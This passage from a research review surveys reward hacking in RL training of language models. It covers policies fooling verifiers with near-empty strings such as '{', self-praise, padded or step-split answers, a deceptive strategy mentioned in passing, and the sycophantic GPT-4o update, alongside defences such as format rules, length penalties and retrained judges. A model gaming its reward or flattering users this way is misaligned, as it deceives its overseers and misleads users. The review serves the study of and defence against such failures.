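With the weak verifier, the reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of the policy's apparent new progress was not recognised by any panel member. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed almost the same increase in exploitation.

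The verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the incorrect credits, the response met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the verifier treated an implied statement as explicit, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. These proportions barely changed during training, so the policy produced more responses that triggered the existing errors rather than finding new kinds of errors to exploit.

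Some of the strong verifier's apparent errors may be errors by the panel. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the models with human experts on other responses, using a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. On medical questions, the strong verifier, gpt-oss-120b, scored 80.2, the panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9, and the weak verifier scored 76.3. These scores are stronger evidence of a difference between the two verifiers than of the panel's superiority to the strong one.

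Results were similar on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where the policy started with a score of 0.214. With the weak verifier, the score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong verifier, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that level.

The researchers also found a way to detect the peak without a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. With the weak verifier, it stopped shrinking in the middle of training, while the reward kept rising to the end.

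### The failure that a stronger verifier did not fix

A verifier can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the policy from the strong medical run with the original model, with and without the rubric. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The same three models also rated both policies from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

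| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics explain much of this pattern. About 90% of their weight went to things a response should contain, and 9% to things it should avoid, such as false statements. During training, the share of satisfied criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things to contain and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for things to avoid. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

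Longer responses contained more false claims because they contained more claims. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more of the content criteria tended to make more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were incorrect was hardly any higher. A patient who reads the whole answer still encounters more errors. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test whether rubrics with heavier penalties would prevent the problem.

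The HealthBench score did not reflect this decline and rose during most of the strong run. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and 76% of their weight goes to things that should be present. A benchmark score can therefore agree with a training reward because both leave out the same thing.

The judges who saw no rubric were told to rate conciseness and to pay special attention to factual errors, so they may have penalised long answers more than patients would. Even so, their ratings of overall quality fell less than half as much with the stronger verifier as with the weak one in both subjects. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each setting, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

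Gpt-oss-120b, the strong verifier here, was also the gold scorer that Liu and colleagues' policies deceived. Rubrics may have made it harder to deceive, since a refusal doesn't meet a criterion such as naming three symptoms. The medical run with the strong verifier may also have been too short for a deceptive strategy to emerge. The HealthBench measurements stopped at step 450, while the strategy in Liu and colleagues' runs emerged after 700 to 1,000 steps, although steps in the two studies are not directly comparable.

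### A judge with a planted bias

Researchers can avoid some uncertainty about the gold scorer by deliberately adding a flaw to the reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 27-billion-parameter judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature. The feature was a set of words, a phrase of blessing, a particular format or self-praise. The score without the bonus served as the gold score, so any flaws in the original judge remained, but the effect of the added flaw was visible.

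A 4-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight combinations of feature and dataset, starting between step 68 and step 478. On instruction-following tasks, it adopted the favoured words by step 116, the format by step 301 and self-praise by step 478, although the bonus was equally large for each. The policy adopted features sooner if they had appeared more often in good responses early in training, probably because it learned them along with whatever made those responses good.

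The experiment also shows how unreliable Arena-Hard can be for detecting self-praise.

| Training | Instruction-following benchmark | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| On the judge without a bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| On the judge with a self-praise bonus | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The self-praising policy followed instructions much worse than the policy trained without the bonus, but it scored higher on Arena-Hard. On medical questions, self-praise lowered both the HealthBench score, from 47.4 to 36.1, and the Arena-Hard score, from 10.6 to 8.5.

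## Tests on problems with known answers

In many of the experiments so far, the gold scorer was another language model, and some policies got undeserved high scores from it too. On mathematics problems with known answers, researchers can check the policy's final answer without relying on a second model. If the reward rises while the share of correct answers doesn't, the reward model is wrong.

These tests use two kinds of reward model. A verifier is given the correct answer and checks whether the policy's answer matches it. Other models are given only the problem and the policy's solution, and must judge whether the solution is right. Verifiers have the easier task, but policies have exploited both kinds of model.

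### Rules that miss correct answers

Huang and colleagues measured how many correct answers hand-written rules miss by testing a widely used set of rules on responses from a strong 32-billion-parameter model. Almost every answer the rules accepted was correct (a precision of 99% to 100%), but they accepted only 88% to 95% of the correct answers (the recall), depending on the dataset. Recall was lower for stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers. It was only 47% on general science questions.

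The researchers then used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with either the rules alone or their hybrid verifier, in which a language model rechecks answers that the rules reject. With the rules alone, the policy's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks peaked at 55.0%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model added, it peaked at 57.3%, and training took about a quarter longer. More than a third of the gain came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

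### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o. On answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

The new verifier did worse in reinforcement learning. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply, while the policy's accuracy as judged by GPT-4o fell steeply towards the end of training. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long meaningless text. The rules did not prevent this, because the hybrid design sends every answer they reject to the language model.

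The same thing happened on two other datasets. The table shows each run's best accuracy, measured on mathematics benchmarks for the first two datasets and on a science benchmark for the third. General-Verifier is a reasoning verifier from another research group.

| Training problems | Rules alone | Rules and General-Verifier | Rules and fine-tuned verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 55.0% | 57.0% | 55.6% |
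| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 58.7% | 60.6% | 55.5% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 41.4% | 45.0% | 35.9% |

On the science questions, even the best result with the fine-tuned verifier was slightly below the policy's accuracy before training (36.4%).

To look for weaknesses directly, the researchers gave each verifier 13 kinds of bad answer to 471 problems. The last three columns show how often each verifier accepted three of those kinds.

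| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Claims to be correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1.5B model, reasons first | 68% | 49% | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
| Fine-tuned version, reasons first | 73% | 62% | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% |
| General-Verifier, reasons first | 90% | 86% | 5.9% | 18.1% | 22.1% |
| xVerify-0.5B, direct verdict | 79% | 62% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| xVerify-3B, direct verdict | 90% | 78% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

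Fine-tuning made the original model more likely to accept empty symbols and less likely to accept gibberish, so the averages alone don't explain why the policy exploited only the fine-tuned version. Lyu and colleagues later found a much larger difference for the exact string "{", which the fine-tuned version accepted on 63% of problems and the original on 13%. General-Verifier also accepted many bad answers, but the policy didn't exploit it in these runs. This fits their account of exposure, in which a policy must produce a flawed answer often enough for training to reinforce it.

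The xVerify models were also reliable in training. With xVerify-3B as the second opinion, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout the run. The policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.4% for the best earlier run on the same data. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation in any of their six runs with the smaller xVerify, even though they had first taught the policy to write the bad answers.

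### Why these results seem to contradict the writing studies

Huang and colleagues conclude that "generative" verifiers are easier to exploit than "discriminative" ones. Their study includes no scalar model, and their "discriminative" verifier, xVerify, is an answer-only judge. The result therefore doesn't contradict Echo-N1 and *Writing-Zero*, where the generative models held up better than the scalar ones.

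The conflict with Liu and colleagues' study of judges is more real, since policies in that study exploited answer-only judges. The difference in task probably explains it. A verifier that sees the correct answer mostly has to match two short expressions, and reasoning adds little when the match is obvious, but an essay can't be rated by matching it to a correct answer.

Huang and colleagues suggest that reasoning can also do harm, because a false claim such as "I know the answer is correct" can steer a verifier's reasoning before it reaches a verdict, whereas a verifier that gives its verdict directly has no reasoning to steer. However, xVerify was also trained on different data from the reasoning verifiers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

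### Near-empty answers

A verifier can still be fooled when it gives a direct verdict. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a training run that collapsed with Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters, as the verifier. The policy stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The verifier marked these as correct. Response length fell below 30 tokens while the KL divergence surged, so reward hacking can make responses much shorter as well as longer.

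The researchers then tested ten near-empty answers on five sets of problems in mathematics and general reasoning. The answers included a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in four languages. They gave every verifier the correct answer and instructed the general-purpose models to reply only "YES" or "NO".

| Verifier | Average acceptance | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
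| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (trained verifier, 7B) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained verifier) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The rates behind these averages vary widely between problem sets. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted fewer than 1% of the near-empty answers on one general reasoning set but 28% on AIME problems.

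In the Qwen2.5 family, the 0.5-billion-parameter model had the lowest false-acceptance rate, but it was also very poor at verifying ordinary answers. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models combined low false-acceptance rates with good accuracy, and the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models were easier to fool than these. By contrast, Huang and colleagues found that the largest model accepted empty symbols only 0.4% of the time.

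The prompts may explain this difference. Huang and colleagues' prompt for untrained verifiers leaves out the question and explicitly tells them to reject nonsense. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from their prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder problems. A large model that sees the question might work out the answer itself, notice that it matches the reference, and overlook that the policy gave no answer. Removing the question helped much less on one of the general reasoning sets, where acceptance fell from 62.3% to 50.1%. Such problems often can't be judged without the question.

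Zhao and colleagues had verifiers write out their reasoning first and took a majority vote over five attempts, with mixed results. Average acceptance fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. On grade-school mathematics, the smaller model's acceptance rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

Training worked better. Multi-sub RM is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had trained on 160,000 labelled responses. To those, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 responses cut off after the first sentence, which usually just restates the task, and labelled them all as wrong. They trained Master-RM on the combined data. It rejected nearly all the near-empty answers, none of which were in its training data, and agreed with human judgements about as well as GPT-4o did.

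Most of the improvement came from the ordinary training data. Average acceptance was 12.6% for the original model, 1.1% for Multi-sub RM and 0.1% for Master-RM. Qwen2.5-72B labeled the 160,000 responses, and it accepts near-empty answers most of the time. The student model didn't develop this weakness, probably because few of its training responses were near-empty. But the fine-tuned verifier in Huang and colleagues' study was also trained on ordinary responses and became more vulnerable to several attacks, so such training doesn't reliably help.

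Newer models vary in how readily they accept bad answers. Lyu and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, with 14 kinds of bad answer, and it accepted essentially only one kind. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) found in *AdvJudge-Zero* that other newer open models still often accept near-empty answers. They also found that further training of one of these judges prevented the collapses that had occurred in 5 of 10 runs on one mathematics dataset and 3 of 10 on another.

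Acceptance rates for the same model also vary a lot between studies. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems, while Zhao and colleagues found rates of 4% to 24%. The problems and setups differed, so developers would need to test a verifier with the prompt and problems they plan to use in training.

### Judges that do not see the answer

Wang studied the harder task, in which the judge is given a problem and a solution but no reference answer. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The judges were untrained models that answered "Yes" or "No" directly, and the reward was an adjusted version of the probability of "Yes". Wang used no KL penalty.

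The table shows accuracy on 200 held-out problems after 150 steps, and the share of the policy's answers to those problems that the judge accepted before and after training. The smaller policy started at 33% accuracy and the larger one at 61%.

| Judge | Accuracy, 0.5B policy | Accepted | Accuracy, 1.5B policy | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9% | 68% → 100% | 43% | 78% → 99% |
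| Qwen2.5-3B | 25% | 57% → 91% | 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 47% → 58% | 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11% | 60% → 91% | 44% | 65% → 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 60% → 88% | not run | not run |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2% | 62% → 100% | not run | not run |
| OLMo-2-7B | 21% | 59% → 94% | not run | not run |

Acceptance rose in every row, but accuracy didn't improve in any. The highest average accuracy at any point in training was less than four percentage points above the starting accuracy, which is within the noise for 200 problems.

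The policies did this with ordinary wrong solutions rather than strange strings. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy correctly found 5, 8 and 28, but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. The Qwen2.5-7B judge gave this solution a reward of 0.82, and a filter for empty or malformed answers would not catch it.

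To check whether the training recipe was at fault, Wang repeated it with a reward for truly correct answers. The larger policy improved by 5.4 percentage points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges caused its earlier failure to improve. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), so it might not have improved much under any reward. However, its accuracy at step 150 was 32% with the true reward and 9% with the weakest Qwen2.5 judge, so that judge caused the sharp decline.

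A trainer who watched accuracy on the training problems would have missed much of this at first. With the Qwen2.5-3B judge, the larger policy's accuracy when sampling answers at random rose by 23 points in 50 steps. When it always chose the most probable next token, accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, which could be noise. The policy had mostly become more consistent at giving the answers it already favoured. The same happened early with the true reward, so it isn't a sign of hacking. But it can make a policy look as if it has learned to solve new problems.

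### Whether the judge or the gap sets the pace

Reward hacking may depend on how much more capable the judge is than the policy, as is commonly thought, or only on the judge's own ability. Wang tried to separate the two by comparing pairs of judges in which the weaker judge was further ahead of its policy.

The judge's ability was measured by its AUC, the chance that it scores a correct solution above an incorrect one. The policy's ability was its accuracy $a$ before training. The gap between them is

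$$\log\frac{\mathrm{AUC}}{1-\mathrm{AUC}} - \log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

Wang measured exploitation by setting a cutoff at which the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training, then tracking the share of wrong answers that scored above it. The fooled fraction is the rise in this share divided by the largest rise possible. If the share rises from 26.5% to 86%, the fooled fraction is (0.86 − 0.265)/(1 − 0.265), or 81%.

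| | 0.5B policy, Qwen2.5-3B judge | 1.5B policy, Qwen2.5-7B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's AUC | 0.844 | 0.873 |
| Policy's accuracy | 33% | 61% |
| Gap | 2.40 | 1.49 |
| Steps until fooled fraction reached 50% | 26 | 90 |
| Fooled fraction in steps 101 to 150 | 82% | 41% |

The policy fooled the judge 3.5 times sooner in the first pair than in the second, and more thoroughly. If the gap determined how quickly this happened, the first pair should have taken at least as long as the second. A second comparison gave the same result.

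Across all 12 combinations of judge and policy, the final fooled fraction had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the gap (−0.80 to 0.34). The judge's ability looks like the better predictor of how deeply a policy exploits it, but 12 combinations are too few to rule out the gap. Neither the judge's AUC nor the gap was clearly correlated with how soon exploitation began. Qwen3-0.6B, the only judge smaller than its policy, was fooled almost completely, but the same policy also fooled Qwen2.5-1.5B almost completely, so that run couldn't show any extra harm from a weaker judge.

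Across model families, a judge's size is a poor predictor of how easily it is fooled. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the smaller policy reached a fooled fraction of 37% with Qwen2.5, 67% with Llama and 85% with OLMo.

A judge's AUC predicted exploitation here, while static accuracy predicted it very poorly in Lyu and colleagues' runs, because the policies exploited different weaknesses. Wang's policies wrote more of the fluent wrong solutions that were already common before training, so a test on the starting policy's answers measured the relevant weakness. The strings that Lyu and colleagues' policies exploited almost never appear in ordinary answers, so a judge can do very well on a test set and still accept them.

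### Rewards for individual steps

A process reward model checks each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. This gives the policy more detailed feedback but also more ways to raise its score. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained 14-billion-parameter process reward models without using known answers. They had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times and labelled each step by majority vote. They then used these reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy with GRPO.

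In early runs, the policy attempted the problem and then added a different one that it could solve. The judge evaluated the added problem and gave a perfect score. With the two judges that checked steps, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps. With a judge that gave only a final verdict, training seemed stable until about step 400, when the policy suddenly began to exploit the judge. Accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero with all three judges. Rahman and colleagues stopped this with simple format rules that required exactly one marked answer and nothing after it.

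Those rules didn't prevent manipulation of the steps themselves. In one variant, the reward was

$$0.4 \times \frac{\text{steps marked correct}}{\text{all steps}} + 0.6 \times \text{final verdict}$$

where the verdict is 1 or 0. Suppose two solutions both fail, and each has one wrong step. The first has 5 steps and earns 0.32, while the second splits the same work into 20 steps and earns 0.38. In a group of just these two, GRPO turns the difference of 0.06 into advantages of −1 and +1. The policy learned to split its work in this way. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, by turning simple additions into several intermediate calculations.

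Another variant divided each step's score by the number of steps. Ten correct steps then earn 0.1 each, while a single correct step earns 1. The policy responded by putting its whole solution into one step.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) saw a third response in *FAPO* when they rewarded the share of steps that came before the first error. The policy wrote down only the steps it was very confident about. Accuracy improved faster than usual at first and then stalled. All three rewards were meant to encourage sound reasoning, but they also depended on how the policy divided up its text, which was easier to change than the reasoning.

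With the format rules in place and a reward based only on the final verdict, Rahman and colleagues' judges worked well.

| Reward | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.5% |
| Match with the known answer | 43.9% |
| Judge that marks each step | 44.1% |
| Judge that explains and marks each step | 47.4% |

The last judge thus gave better results than the known answers did. It led by a single problem on each of the two AIME tests, and by about 3.7 points on average when the researchers sampled 16 answers to each problem. A learned reward can therefore be more useful than a correct one, but the comparison isn't entirely even. The judge's training labels came from a larger and newer model, so the policy could benefit indirectly from that model's knowledge.

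Majority voting was useful for making the judge's training labels but failed as a direct reward. When the researchers rewarded the policy for agreeing with the most common of its own 16 answers, training went well for about 150 steps. The policy then learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned the highest possible reward.

### Right answers from flawed reasoning

Known answers are not a perfect standard either, since a policy can reach the correct answer by guessing or by making mistakes that cancel out. Ding and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to check solutions from three language models for such cases. Between 20% and 40% of the solutions with correct answers contained flawed reasoning. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to match known answers, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of flawed solutions stayed around 30%.

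Punishing these solutions as harshly as wrong answers raised final accuracy but slowed early progress. A weak policy may have no sound solutions to learn from, and a flawed solution that reaches the right answer still contains useful steps. Ding and colleagues therefore trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to find the flaws, and gave a reward of 1 to sound solutions, 0 to flawed solutions with the right answer, and −1 to wrong answers.

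GRPO then goes from reinforcing flawed solutions to discouraging them as the policy improves. In a group with two flawed solutions and six wrong answers, the average reward is −0.75, so the flawed solutions are above average and become more likely. Later, a group might contain four sound solutions, two flawed ones and two wrong answers, which raises the average to 0.25, so the flawed solutions become less likely.

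Policies trained this way produced fewer flawed solutions and were more accurate on two mathematics competitions and a science benchmark, without writing longer responses. Training took less than 20% longer. Qwen3-32B both labeled the judge's training data and measured the share of flawed solutions, so part of the measured decline could reflect errors it shares with the judge. The gains in accuracy don't depend on either model's assessments.

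## Reports from large-scale training

Commercial developers train policies far larger than those in most controlled experiments. DeepSeek-R1 has about 660 billion parameters, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has about a trillion. The developers' technical reports describe the rewards they used and some of what went wrong, but these reports are weaker evidence than an experiment. Few include a control, because a run of this size costs too much to repeat with only the reward model changed. ByteDance's comparison of three reward sources is a partial exception, although each source scored different tasks. Companies also choose which failures to publish, and they mostly describe problems they believe they have fixed.

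### Limiting exposure to a learned reward

DeepSeek used no learned reward for mathematics, programming and logic. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company's engineers had observed policies exploiting neural reward models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining those models takes a lot of compute and complicates the process.

For other requests, DeepSeek used scalar reward models but limited how long the policy trained on them. The final stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the last 400, because DeepSeek found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. If this stage kept the earlier batch size of 512 responses, those 400 steps produced about 205,000 responses. A flaw that appears in one of every ten thousand responses would appear about 20 times, versus about 500 times in the full DeepSeek-R1-Zero run.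 The limit gives the policy less time to learn to exploit the reward model's errors but doesn't correct them.

DeepSeek also had the helpfulness model score only the final summary, so nothing in the policy's reasoning could raise the score directly. The safety model scored the whole response, because harmful content can appear in the reasoning too.

The published evidence of hacking is the plot in which the helpfulness reward rises while performance on Codeforces falls. Some of that decline could instead come from narrow training. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that training on one type of task at a time often permanently damaged performance on others, even with checkable rewards, while training on all of them together gave stable gains. A second run on the same requests with a different reward would have helped separate the effects of hacking from those of narrow training.

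The plot also doesn't show a policy exploiting a learned reward on reasoning tasks, the problem DeepSeek wanted to avoid. Rahman and colleagues found that learned judges worked well in mathematics once simple format rules had blocked the worst exploits, though their policy had only 7 billion parameters.

### Controlling length

The company MiniMax used generative reward models for general tasks and found that they gave longer outputs higher scores regardless of reasoning quality. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes collecting answers from several models for each open-ended request and running a tournament to choose a reference answer. The reward model then compared the policy's response with the reference and scored it −1 if it was worse, 0 if similar and 1 if better.

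MiniMax's reward was bounded, pairwise and tied to a reference answer, but the policy still exploited the judge's preference for length. In Echo-N1, two similar features, a reference answer and a binary reward, each delayed hacking of a scalar reward model.

MiniMax tried to fix the judge before training the policy. It varied the lengths and sources of the judge's training data, added adversarial examples and changed the model's architecture. These measures often failed once reinforcement learning began, even when the judge had performed well in offline tests. MiniMax therefore monitored output length during training. When outputs grew longer without gains in task success or depth of reasoning, engineers recalibrated the judge. They also clipped and normalised the rewards to reduce the influence of extreme scores.

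MiniMax describes its monitoring metrics only in general terms, so other developers can't tell how sensitive they were. Recalibration also makes the reward curve harder to read, because scores from before and after a change come from different judges.

Length grew for a different reason when NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano. The judge was given only the final answer, yet responses quickly became longer, mostly in the reasoning. NVIDIA argues that this is not reward hacking, since the policy was using more computation to get a better score. That is plausible, because text hidden from the judge can't affect the score directly. But the longer reasoning could still have helped the policy find answers that the judge overrated.

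Whatever the cause, NVIDIA considered the extra reasoning wasteful for ordinary requests and added a length adjustment. For each response in a group, it calculated

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the length of the reasoning. It subtracted the group's average $w$, multiplied the result by 0.5 and added it to the reward. Four responses with 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens of reasoning would get adjustments of about +0.22, +0.09, −0.03 and −0.28. NVIDIA applied the same formula to the length of the answer.

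Length always separates the shortest and longest responses by 0.5 points, whether they differ by ten tokens or ten thousand. Reasoning length and answer length together can therefore put two responses a full point apart, on a scale where the judge rates helpfulness from 1 to 5. NVIDIA gave a further bonus of 0.5 to the response with the shortest reasoning, and another to the one with the shortest answer. To avoid rewarding short but poor answers, it gave each bonus only if the judge had placed that response in roughly the top fifth of its group. Verbosity fell by 30% during training, and NVIDIA saw no loss of accuracy.

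Length limits can also do harm. In the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot reports that models trained under a rigid token budget often failed to use extra tokens later on hard problems that needed them. Its solution alternates between two phases. In one, the policy must stay within a budget, but only on problems it already solves often enough. In the other, it can write up to the maximum length. On an earlier Kimi model, this cut output length by 25% to 30% with little effect on performance.

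### A policy that judges itself

Moonshot used Kimi K2 as its own judge. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model writes several responses to an open-ended request and compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics. Some rubrics describe general values such as clarity, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of request. Two further rules target reward hacking. A response must not open by complimenting the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is good.

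Moonshot's rule against self-justification targets behaviour that also appeared in the *Writing-Zero* experiments. Moonshot also added a check for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. It does not say how often these behaviours occurred, but the rule and the check suggest that its engineers had seen or expected them.

Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics, although they remove one exploit, may also reward the model for sounding more certain than it should, because they penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong" and favour a single clear recommendation.

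A judge that shares the policy's weaknesses may fail to notice them. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators that develop together often come to share blind spots. Moonshot tried to counter this by continually updating the judge on the policy's recent answers to problems with checkable solutions. This helps with essays and advice only if skill at judging mathematics and code carries over to them.

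In July 2025, the finished model ranked fifth overall and first among open models on LMSYS Arena, based on over 3,000 votes by users comparing anonymous responses. Those votes are better evidence of quality than its 85.0% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, because Liu and colleagues' deceptive policy scored higher on those prompts. But the votes reflect the whole model, including its pretraining, so they don't measure how much the self-judging contributed.

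### What developers use now

Moonshot's 2026 report describes a wider use of generative reward models. Kimi K2.5 still gets rule-based rewards wherever a program can check the result. Generative reward models add finer judgements, such as whether an answer has the right level of detail, for coding and search agents as well as for chat. To reduce hacking, Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics for different contexts, so the policy can't tailor its responses to a single one.

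| Model | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks | Protection against exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | rules and tests | scalar | preference rewards only in the last 400 steps |
| MiniMax-M1 (2025) | rules, or a generative verifier | generative, against a reference answer | monitoring and recalibration |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | rules, tests and some judges | the policy itself, in pairs | rules against praise and self-justification |
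| Nemotron 3 Nano (2025) | programs and some judges | generative, in pairs | length adjustment |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | rules, plus generative judgements | generative | several rubrics |

All the later models in the table use generative reward models for open-ended tasks, but this does not prove that the method is robust. NVIDIA said it chose generative models because other groups had found that they generalise better and reduce hacking. If several companies rely on the same few studies, their decisions are not independent tests of the method. Engineers can also change a generative model's rubric without collecting new preference labels, which is a practical advantage.

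NVIDIA trained its own judge from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The judge reasons about two responses, rates each from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1 to 6. Reinforcement learning penalised it for the total distance between these three scores and the labels, with an extra penalty of 10 for a malformed verdict. If the labels are 4, 2 and 2 and the judge answers 5, 2 and 1, its reward is −2. The reward does not measure the quality of the reasoning, which may be a weakness both here and in Raychev and colleagues' much smaller reasoning judges.

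### Instability with other causes

Some failures in large runs have nothing to do with the reward model. In one of MiniMax's runs, the reward did not rise. The software that generated responses and the software that trained the policy assigned different probabilities to the same tokens, although the probabilities should have been identical. MiniMax traced the error to low numerical precision in the model's output layer. When MiniMax increased the precision there, the correlation between the two sets of probabilities rose to about 0.99, and the reward began to rise.

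Another failure appeared when MiniMax raised the maximum response length in stages from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens. Late in each stage, the ends of long responses became garbled. MiniMax found that bad responses were lengthening faster than good ones and reaching the length limit first, so penalties accumulated on their final sections. This phase of training favoured hard mathematics and programming problems, which rules and tests can check, so a flawed reward model is an unlikely cause. MiniMax changed how it averaged the update over tokens and responses, and tightened the limits on the size of each update.

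The policy could also get stuck repeating itself, and the large gradients from these long responses could destabilize training. MiniMax stopped any response in which 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 0.99. At a probability of 0.99, with the remaining 1% on a single alternative, the entropy per token is only 0.056 nats. Growing length and falling entropy could therefore result from repetition instead of reward hacking, and a trainer would have to read the responses to find out.

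### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the cases so far, developers found the problem during training, but OpenAI released an affected model to the public. On April 25, 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began to restore the previous version on April 28.

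OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

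Changing the weights can have this effect even when the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while the user-feedback signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.14. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.02, and training begins to favour it. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not said what its weights were.

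OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new model, but the trial's measures included thumbs-up ratings, so it partly measured the same kind of feedback the model had been trained on. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

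OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. After a fuller review, published a few days later, it also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, went further and called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

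OpenAI describes this as an early assessment. It did not publish training runs with and without the new signal, so the size of that signal's effect is unknown. It also did not say whether its primary reward model was scalar or generative. The case does show that human feedback can reward the wrong behaviour, and a more accurate model of that feedback would not fix this. The failure became public because millions of people could see the result, but companies may never report similar failures that they catch before release.

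### Sensitivity to what the grader rewards

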